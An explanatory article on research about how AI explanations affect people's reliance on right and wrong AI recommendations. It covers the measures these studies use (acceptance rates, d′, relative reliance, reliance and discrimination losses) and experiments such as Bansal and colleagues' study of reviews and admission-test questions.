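# Explanations that raise human reliance on wrong AI answers as much as right ones

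## Recommendations, explanations and reliance

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious region, a judge rules on bail using a computed estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending, or a fact-checker assesses a claim after seeing a language model's verdict. Many of these systems also give an explanation, which is anything presented as a reason for the recommendation. Explanations can help people see when to follow the system. But they also persuade, and in a number of experiments they have made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is and which kinds of explanation avoid it.

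*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the setup used to study reliance on AI recommendations to the judge-advisor framework in research on human advice, where one person (the advisor) offers an opinion and another (the judge) decides what to do with it. Studies that put an AI system in the advisor's place multiplied around 2020. They typically used systems that output a single label, such as "true" or "false", which makes reliance easy to observe by checking whether the person accepts the label.

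### Four outcomes

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims such as that Neptune has been visited by only one spacecraft and has more than 13 moons. This claim is true. Voyager 2, which flew past in 1989, is still the only spacecraft to have visited, and the Wikipedia evidence in the study gave the number of known moons as 14. Suppose an AI system recommends a verdict to a reviewer who has to rule on the claim. The system may be right ("true") or wrong ("false"), and the reviewer may accept or reject its verdict, so there are four possible outcomes.

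| | AI recommends "true" (right) | AI recommends "false" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct decision | Overreliance |
| Reviewer rejects | Underreliance | Correct decision |

Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Over many claims, the table gives the shares of right and wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, which would be 100% and 0% for an ideal reviewer. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, since one who accepts everything also accepts 100% of the right recommendations. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong (measured by d′) from a general readiness to accept (the criterion).

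Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. If the reviewer already thought the Neptune claim false before she saw the system's wrong verdict, she ends up wrong and in agreement with the system, but the system did not cause her error. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice. On that view, overreliance happens only when someone starts out right and switches after seeing wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about ten that compared only the final decision with the advice and ten that also considered the first answer. Percentages from the two groups are not directly comparable. The wider definition does little harm in studies of explanations, because a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without explanations will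 contain roughly as many people who would have erred anyway.

People both underrely and overrely on AI, and overreliance is not always the larger error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities to be helped, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right (the narrower definition of overreliance). But the rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, is mostly about underreliance, in which people overrule a system that is more accurate than they are and often do worse than it would have done alone.

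That comparison with the system alone matters for deciding whether the pairing is worthwhile. A pairing achieves complementary performance when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found complementary performance in none of them. In one study of spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

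What complementary performance demands can be worked out from the table. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *H* the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts and *F* the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one, so the accuracy of the pair is

*a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*).

The pair beats the AI only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*), the errors she catches, exceeds *a*(1 − *H*), the right answers she rejects. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 claims. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of the right answers loses eight, so she must catch more than eight of the 20 wrong ones for the pair to beat the AI. If she accepts everything, the pair scores the same as the AI. An explanation that only makes her accept more answers can therefore raise the pair's accuracy when the AI is usually right, even though she also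 accepts more of its mistakes.

### Kinds of explanation

Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of fact-checking a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A simple highlight might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A more elaborate one links phrases across the claim and the evidence, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

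*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used way of producing highlights. LIME makes many copies of the input, each with some words or image patches removed, and records the system's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The words or patches with the largest weights become the explanation. For a diagnosis of flu, the highlights might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

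In one of their image examples, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the explanation showed that the snow was the reason. In another example, an image-recognition network from Google labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They remarked that this explanation, by contrast, increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong, because the fretboard is a reasonable feature to use.

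Written rationales give the reason for an answer in sentences. For the Neptune claim, ChatGPT wrote that Voyager 2 was the only spacecraft to have visited the planet, gave the date of the flyby, and added that Neptune has 14 known moons, the largest being Triton. Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from those that explain and then predict. When a system predicts first, the answer is fixed before the rationale is written, so the rationale cannot have contributed to it.

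Reasoning traces are the text that a language model produces before its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes one for an exam problem, the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*^*x*) from −π/2 to π/2. The trace, from the model DeepSeek R1, restates the question and gives a symmetry rule that removes the denominator. It then raises doubts about whether the rule applies, derives it again, integrates by parts and reaches the correct answer, π²/4 − 2. A second model condensed the trace into a short summary that applies the rule and calculates the answer without any of the hesitation. Summaries deserve separate attention because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the raw traces, as Palod and colleagues note.

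### Reporting a process and arguing for an answer

Any of these forms may look like an account of how the system reached its answer without being one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the system's real reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that he takes for the system's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would be acting on grounds that the system never used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation persuades people towards the system's prediction whether or not the prediction is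 correct.

The integral problem shows how hard it is to see the difference. Besides the trace and its summary, Palod and colleagues prepared a one-sided explanation, which argues only for the recommended answer. They gave a different model, DeepSeek V3, the problem and the answer, and instructed it to explain why the answer was correct. It produced much the same symmetry argument and the same integration by parts, in textbook form. A reader could easily mistake this for the working that led to the answer, although DeepSeek V3 had no part in finding it. Palod and colleagues gave the same instruction for problems where the answer was wrong.

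A language model will usually produce an explanation even when the answer it is asked to explain is wrong. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the true Neptune claim was false, it wrote that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

Highlights and reasoning traces come closer to reporting how a system reached its answer, but they do so only partly. LIME approximates a system's behaviour close to one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful explanation in this simple form if the behaviour there is complicated enough. A model generates its reasoning trace first and then uses it as input when generating the answer. But *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the trace can read as a valid derivation without being the computation the model performed, and can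 omit factors that affected the result.

A reader who knew whether the explanation was faithful still could not decide from that alone whether to accept the answer. The fretboard may well have led the network to "electric guitar", but the label was wrong. DeepSeek V3 wrote its argument to order, but the mathematics is sound, and a reader who can follow it may use it to confirm the answer.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The original hope was that people would use their own knowledge to reject an answer whose explanation made no sense, such as a "wolf" label based on the snow in a picture.

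### How an experiment works

To measure how an explanation affects reliance, researchers need to compare people who see it with similar people who do not, on answers whose correctness is known. In a study that is typical in most respects, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and randomly assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Everyone saw mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, each with an AI answer. One group saw nothing more. The other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. Participants then judged whether each answer was correct.

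Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and attitude to AI, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the explanation. Because the researchers already know which answers are right, they can sort every judgment into one of the four outcomes. Each participant got eight problems, of which the AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which removes differences in difficulty from that part of the comparison. The rest were drawn at random from a larger pool so that the findings would not depend on a few hand-picked problems.

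A study may use an AI that is wrong half the time because, with a nearly perfect system, participants would see too few wrong answers for researchers to measure how often they accept them. Such an AI is a poor model of most products. The study's overall accuracy figures do not carry over directly to a system that seldom errs, and people who rarely see errors may also behave differently.

Payment gives participants a reason to care; without it, some would click through and accept or reject at random. Palod and colleagues paid $3.00 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgment, up to $5.00 in all. The terms of a bonus can also discourage blind agreement. In their review classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues set the threshold for an extra bonus above the AI's own accuracy, so that nobody could earn it by agreeing every time.

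What an experiment can show depends on its comparison group, which varies between studies. Palod and colleagues compare each explanation with the bare AI answer, which isolates the effect of the explanation. In the study by Si and colleagues, the baseline group saw only the claim, with no AI verdict, so any difference between that group and the explanation group reflects the combined effect of the verdict and its explanation. Bansal and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, the recommendation plus the AI's confidence score, because they reasoned that an explanation should add something to a number most systems can already supply.

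Studies also differ in when participants see the advice. In a one-step design, they see the recommendation before answering. In a two-step design, they answer first, then see the recommendation and can revise their answer. The narrower definitions of overreliance and underreliance require the two-step design, which Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets researchers see who changed their mind, but it also makes participants think through the problem before seeing any advice, which many people using AI at work or at home presumably don't do.

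The participants also limit what these experiments can establish. In 20 of the 22 studies, they were lay people or online crowd workers. A crowd worker with a few cents at stake on a book review may treat an explanation quite differently from a radiologist reading a patient's scan. About a third of the studies also used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

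## How to tell an explanation that informs from one that persuades

An explanation informs people if it helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it may only have persuaded them. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without the explanation. Many studies have measured something else, such as how much users trust the system, how well they can predict its output, or how accurate their decisions are overall.

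### Trust ratings and prediction tasks

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected users' own ratings, for example of trust, confidence or usefulness. Sun found that people who reported relying more on an AI system also agreed with its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But people can agree with wrong advice as well as right. Sun also found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the system less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These effects were small, but they suggest that a design that gets people to check the evidence could receive lower trust ratings.

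*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings and prediction tasks with actual decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four other plates it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a participant could work out by comparing the photograph with the similar plates.

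In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
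| Decision task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: right answers accepted | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: wrong answers accepted | 37% | 52% |

Accuracy on the prediction task did not reveal the 15-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers. Trust was misleading among the decision-makers, because they trusted the ingredient lists more, and those lists led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Participants in the prediction task did favour the better design, but Buçinca and colleagues could not know it was better until they ran the decision task.

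Buçinca and colleagues think the mismatch comes from effort. Predicting an AI's output from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person making a decision can skim or skip it. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and the researchers suspect that decision-makers accepted the recommendation to save themselves the work. They add that the lists may have made the AI look more competent. The experiments did not test either idea directly. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them attend to the explanations, but the sample was small and mostly graduate students.

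A simpler reason to doubt prediction tasks is also that a decision-maker can already see what the AI recommends and needs to know whether it is right. Someone who has learnt that the wolf-husky classifier responds to snow can predict its labels very well, but still has to look at the animal to know whether a label is correct.

### Why higher accuracy is not enough

Explanations also raised the accuracy of decisions about the plates, from 68% to 74%. That gain alone doesn't show that the explanations succeeded, because the same rise can occur when people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, as an invented example shows.

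A reviewer who checks claims with an AI's help might accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones when it gives no explanations. With explanations, she might accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 68% | 74% |
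| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right (80% AI) | 87.5% | 86.5% |

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 claims. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right on 68 claims. With explanations, she accepts 64 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so she gains eight claims, loses two, and is right on 74. If the AI is right on only 50 claims, she gains five and loses five, and her accuracy stays at 65%. When the rates at which she accepts right and wrong answers both rise by *r*, her accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *r*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Equal rises will therefore look like an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

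With the AI that was right 80% of the time, the reviewer could have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every answer without reading it. The answers she accepted were also slightly less reliable with explanations (64 of 74 right, or 86.5%) than without them (56 of 64, or 87.5%).

Accuracy also weights all errors equally. An explanation that leads people to accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones raises accuracy, but it does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is easy to imagine in medicine.

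Accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and only eight underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without underreliance. Measuring only how often people accept wrong answers, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, is not enough either, because an explanation that led people to reject all of the AI's answers would score very well.

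### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. Suppose that each answer leaves the reviewer with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but there is a lot of overlap. The standard model treats the impressions left by right and by wrong answers as two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the two acceptance rates:

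*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* is the normal quantile, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The criterion uses the same two numbers:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A criterion of zero means the reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting.

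Without explanations, the reviewer's d′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78 before rounding, and her criterion is −0.14. With explanations, d′ is 0.84 and the criterion is −0.42. Nearly all of the change is in how readily she accepts answers. If d′ had stayed the same while her acceptance of right answers rose to 80%, she would have accepted about 52.5% of wrong ones. She accepted 50%, so by this measure she became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment with a few hundred judgments in each group could not detect an improvement this small.

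The likelihood ratio of acceptance answers a different question, which is how much someone else should conclude from the fact that the reviewer accepted an answer:

likelihood ratio = *H* / *F*

The odds that an answer she accepts is right equal the odds that it was right to begin with, multiplied by this ratio. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the starting odds are 4 to 1. Without explanations the ratio is 1.75, so the odds after acceptance are 7 to 1. With explanations the ratio is 1.6 and the odds are 6.4 to 1, the same slight drop as in the table. Her rejections become more informative, however, as the chance that a rejected answer is wrong rises from 33% to 38%.

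In the decision task with the plates of food, the average rates give a d′ of about 1.10 and a criterion of about −0.22 with the similar plates, and a d′ of about 0.83 and a criterion of about −0.46 with the ingredient lists. People with ingredient lists accepted the AI's answers more readily and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether equal rises are equal

The explanations raised the reviewer's acceptance of right and wrong answers equally in absolute terms, by ten percentage points each. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong answers rose more, by a quarter compared with a seventh for right answers. On the scale of d′, acceptance of wrong answers rose a little less than acceptance of right ones.

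The disagreement grows when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 89% to 99% and of wrong ones from 40% to 50%. Both rise by ten points, but d′ jumps from 1.48 to 2.33 because the reviewer now rejects only 1 in 100 right answers, down from 11. If acceptance instead rises from 50% to 60% for right answers and from 1% to 11% for wrong ones, d′ falls from 2.33 to 1.48 because a reviewer who almost never accepted wrong answers now does so fairly often.

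At 0% or 100%, *z* is infinite and d′ has no finite value. This happens often when each participant sees only a few answers of each kind. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total number of answers. A participant who accepts four right answers out of four then gets a rate of 90%, and one who accepts 40 out of 40 gets about 99%. Their d′ values will differ even though neither rejected any right answers. Pooling all participants avoids this problem, but it mixes people with different criteria.

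The best scale depends on the purpose. Multiplying the percentage-point changes in reliance by the number of right and wrong answers gives the number of mistakes an explanation adds or prevents. d′ is more suitable for measuring whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, if its assumptions about the distributions are roughly true.

Many studies use another scale, the odds of acceptance, because their statistical models do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI's advice was combined into one recommendation and by 3.8 when it came in parts. But in one of these comparisons, people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence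 that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, since the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between the two.

The result is compatible with exactly equal effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers, and also with a modest difference in either direction. The estimated difference was about 0.14 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.165. The invented reviewer's odds of accepting a right answer rise by a factor of 1.71 and of accepting a wrong one by a factor of 1.5, a difference of 0.13 on the same scale.

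### How often people follow, and how well

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* how accurate people can be on two-option decisions for each share of an AI's recommendations they follow. If the AI is right 70% of the time and someone follows 70% of its recommendations, her accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones she follows. Conversely, she could be 70% accurate while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of the AI's recommendations.

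Two imaginary explanations illustrate the danger of looking only at accuracy. Without an explanation, a person follows half of the AI's recommendations at random and is 50% accurate. With the first explanation, she follows only 30% of them, all correct. With the second, she follows 90%, and the 10% she rejects are all correct recommendations. Her accuracy is 60% in both cases.

With this framework, readers of older studies can work out separately how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. The calculation needs three figures that papers often publish: the AI's accuracy, the share of recommendations followed and the final accuracy. Adding the three percentages, subtracting 100 and halving the result gives the share of all cases in which people followed a right recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which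 people with static explanations followed 85.9% of an AI's recommendations. The AI was right 67.4% of the time, and the people's final answers were right 61.5% of the time. They therefore accepted about 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, which shows that they could not tell the two apart.

The framework also shows when complementary performance is impossible. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI alone, however well she chooses which to follow. A person can also beat an AI by chance. If the AI gets seven of ten answers right and she follows seven picked at random, she has an 18% chance of outperforming it. A small study could therefore report complementary performance among people who cannot spot the AI's errors.

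Schoeffer and colleagues propose a summary score, *Q*, that is less convincing. It runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given level of acceptance, to 1, for the highest. With the 80% AI, the invented reviewer's *Q* falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when she gets explanations, although her d′ rises slightly. This happens because, over the middle range of acceptance levels, *Q* equals the share of wrong answers she rejects and gives no separate weight to how she treats right ones.

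The formula for *Q* includes the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe *Q* as independent of it and therefore suitable for comparing studies. Someone who follows 95% of recommendations at random would score about 0.3 with an AI that is 70% accurate and 0.1 with one that is 90% accurate. It is safer to compare studies by the two acceptance rates.

### Advice that changes someone's mind

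Neither d′ nor the Karlsruhe framework takes account of what people would have answered without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this matters, especially ethically. A doctor whom an AI talks out of a correct diagnosis is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway. They therefore use a two-step design, count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

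- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which she switches to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer

Suppose the invented reviewer, before seeing any advice, is right on 60 of the 100 claims, and that she never abandons an answer with which the AI agrees. Her acceptance rates of 70% and 40%, and then 80% and 50%, could arise like this:

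| | Claims | Accepted without explanations | Accepted with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| AI right, first answer wrong | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| AI wrong, first answer wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AI wrong, first answer right | 12 | 0 | 2 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 25% to 50%, and relative self-reliance falls from 100% to 83%. The overall rates do not show that the AI never misled her without explanations but misled her twice with them. All eight wrong answers she accepted without explanations were mistakes she had already made.

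*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the input, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the directions are consistent with examples mostly making people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so the two ratios have to be read together, like the two acceptance rates.

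Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, so the ratios don't cover the eight claims on which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. An explanation that helped her notice and correct a shared mistake would not change the ratios, and neither would one that made her more certain of it.

### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

A person may do worse than she could with an AI's help because she follows it too often or too rarely, or because she follows it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from how often she follows the AI separately from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and they define her reliance level as the share of these cases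 where she goes with the AI. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one.

Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but could choose the best occasions. The reliance loss is the gap between the unrestricted ideal score and this restricted one. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted score and the real person's score. They divide both losses by the margin between the unrestricted ideal score and that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, to measure the losses relative to the possible gain from working together.

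The reviewer and the AI disagree on 44 claims, and the AI is right on 32 of them. An ideal decision-maker who always sided with whichever was right would get 92 of the 100 claims right. Without explanations, the reviewer sides with the AI only eight times and gets 68 claims right. The AI was right all eight times, so nobody could do better at that reliance level, and the whole loss of 24 claims is reliance loss. With explanations, she sides with the AI 18 times. The best possible score at that level is 78, and she gets 74, so her reliance loss falls to 14 claims, but she now has a discrimination loss of four. By this definition, the reviewer underrelies on the AI both with and without explanations, even though explanations increased her acceptance of wrong answers.

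The result depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could know. If nothing about the 44 claims indicated who was right, the best policy would be to side with the AI every time, and working together would not improve on the AI's 80%. In tasks built on long texts, almost every case is unique, so researchers can only put bounds on the ideal score. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main analysis and checked that their conclusions held with a more conservative estimate.

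Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues, who had asked people to answer questions from a law-school admission test with AI help and suspected that explanations failed to improve accuracy because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, with or without explanations, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss. If that is right, warning people to trust the AI less would have done little good, and they instead needed help seeing which of its answers were wrong.

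Other reanalysed data suggest that reliance loss and discrimination loss need different remedies. In a study of predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the hotel-review study, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgments, so that experiment is a poor test of whether explanations can produce complementary performance.

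The method requires the person's own answers as well as her final decisions, and it assumes that she chooses between her answer and the AI's instead of arriving at a third. It also does not identify the cause of a discrimination loss, which may occur because people misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or when they are likely to be right themselves.

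## Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers

The law-school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed came from experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran because they doubted the earlier evidence for explanations. In every earlier study they collected, the AI alone did better than people with its help. People predicting incomes were right 65% of the time on their own and 73% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When people estimated house prices, the AI's help cut their average error from $331,000 to $232,000, but the AI's own average error was $200,000. In the study of plates of food, the AI alone did slightly better than the people it advised.

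When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept the AI's answers. People also have little chance to show that they can catch the AI's errors, because it makes few and they may make the same ones themselves. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate.

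### Matching the AI to the people it advised

The 1,626 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for book reviews, and the rest answered questions from a preparation book for the US law-school admission test.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Admission test |
|---|---|---|---|
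| People recruited | 566 | 552 | 508 |
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy without help (pilot studies) | 87% | 85% | 67% |

Not everyone recruited took part in full, because each task began with screening questions. About 100 people finished in each condition. (The paper's figures for the admission test do not add up. It reports that 35% of the 508 recruits passed the screening and finished, which is about 178 people, too few for 100 per condition.)

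Apart from a group who worked alone, everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. What else they saw depended on their condition:

- confidence only: nothing more
- top-answer reasons: reasons for the recommended answer
- top-two reasons: reasons for the recommended answer and for the next most likely one
- adaptive reasons: reasons for the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and for both answers when it was not

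For the reviews, the explanations were highlights that LIME generated from the AI's behaviour. In one example, where a researcher chose the highlights by hand instead, the AI labelled a negative book review positive with 62.7% confidence. The screen highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the "positive" button and, because confidence was low, the most negative sentence in the colour of the "negative" button.

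For the admission test, the reasons were written arguments. Bansal and colleagues found no software that could produce reasonable ones, so one of them shortened the preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Participants therefore had to follow the logic, because they could not recognise a wrong answer by a clumsier explanation. Language models can now write such arguments, as they did for Palod and colleagues.

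The design was one-step, so overreliance here has its wider meaning. Participants learnt after each question whether they had been right. The bonuses gave them less reason to avoid blind agreement on the admission test than on the reviews, because the test's bonuses began at 30% and 50% accuracy and someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 65%.

### What the reasons changed

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone (complementary performance). Those who also saw reasons for the AI's top answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence scores also produced complementary performance on the other two tasks, where people were 2.2% (book reviews) and 20.1% (admission test) more accurate, in relative terms, than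 people working alone. No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score in any task.

Accuracy barely changed because, on the beer reviews and the admission test, reasons for the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the reviews, which have only two possible answers, these accuracies also give the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues present nearly all of these rates in a chart without giving the numbers.

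On the beer reviews, acceptance of the AI's wrong answers probably rose by several times as many percentage points as acceptance of its right ones. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on eight, so for each one-point rise in acceptance of right answers, acceptance of wrong answers has to rise by 5.25 points to cancel the gain in accuracy, and overall accuracy did not rise. This estimate is uncertain because the true change in accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of about two and a half points to a gain of half a point. But even with a gain of half a point, a one-point rise for right answers would imply a rise of about two points for wrong ones.

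Such an unequal rise can occur even if people remain about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people shown confidence scores accepted 95% of right answers and 42.5% of wrong ones, which would make them 89% accurate. If reasons raised acceptance of right answers to 96% and accuracy stayed the same, acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise to about 48%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, would hardly change (1.83 before and 1.81 after). People already accepted nearly all of the right answers, so if they became more willing to accept answers in general, the increase would be mostly in wrong ones.

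A later reanalysis of the review data supports the view that the explanations gave people little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimated how much each kind of explanation could add, for an ideal user, to the information already in people's own judgments. The estimate was close to zero for both sets of reviews, even when a researcher had picked the highlights. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

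### The exception on book reviews

On the book reviews, reasons for the AI's top answer improved accuracy by 5% over confidence scores alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learnt to distrust the AI. Most of its mistakes on these reviews were ones that most people would not have made, and the feedback after each question made them obvious. One participant reported trying to take the AI's advice into account, giving up after it got two answers wrong, and reading every review carefully from then on. In a sample of participants who described how they had used the AI, 30% of those working on the book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the admission test.

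This could explain why the reasons failed to mislead people, but not why people shown reasons did better than people shown confidence scores, who saw the same mistakes in the same order and got the same feedback. Perhaps the highlights drew attention to the weakness of the AI's case, as the snow did in the wolf pictures, but the experiment did not test that. The gain of five percentage points is also small. Each person saw eight wrong answers, so it amounts to less than half a review per person.

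Bansal and colleagues also point out that the task may matter, for example whether people choose between two options or several. The exception still suggests that the persuasive effect of explanations can disappear when people can easily see the AI's errors.

### Adding the second answer when confidence is low

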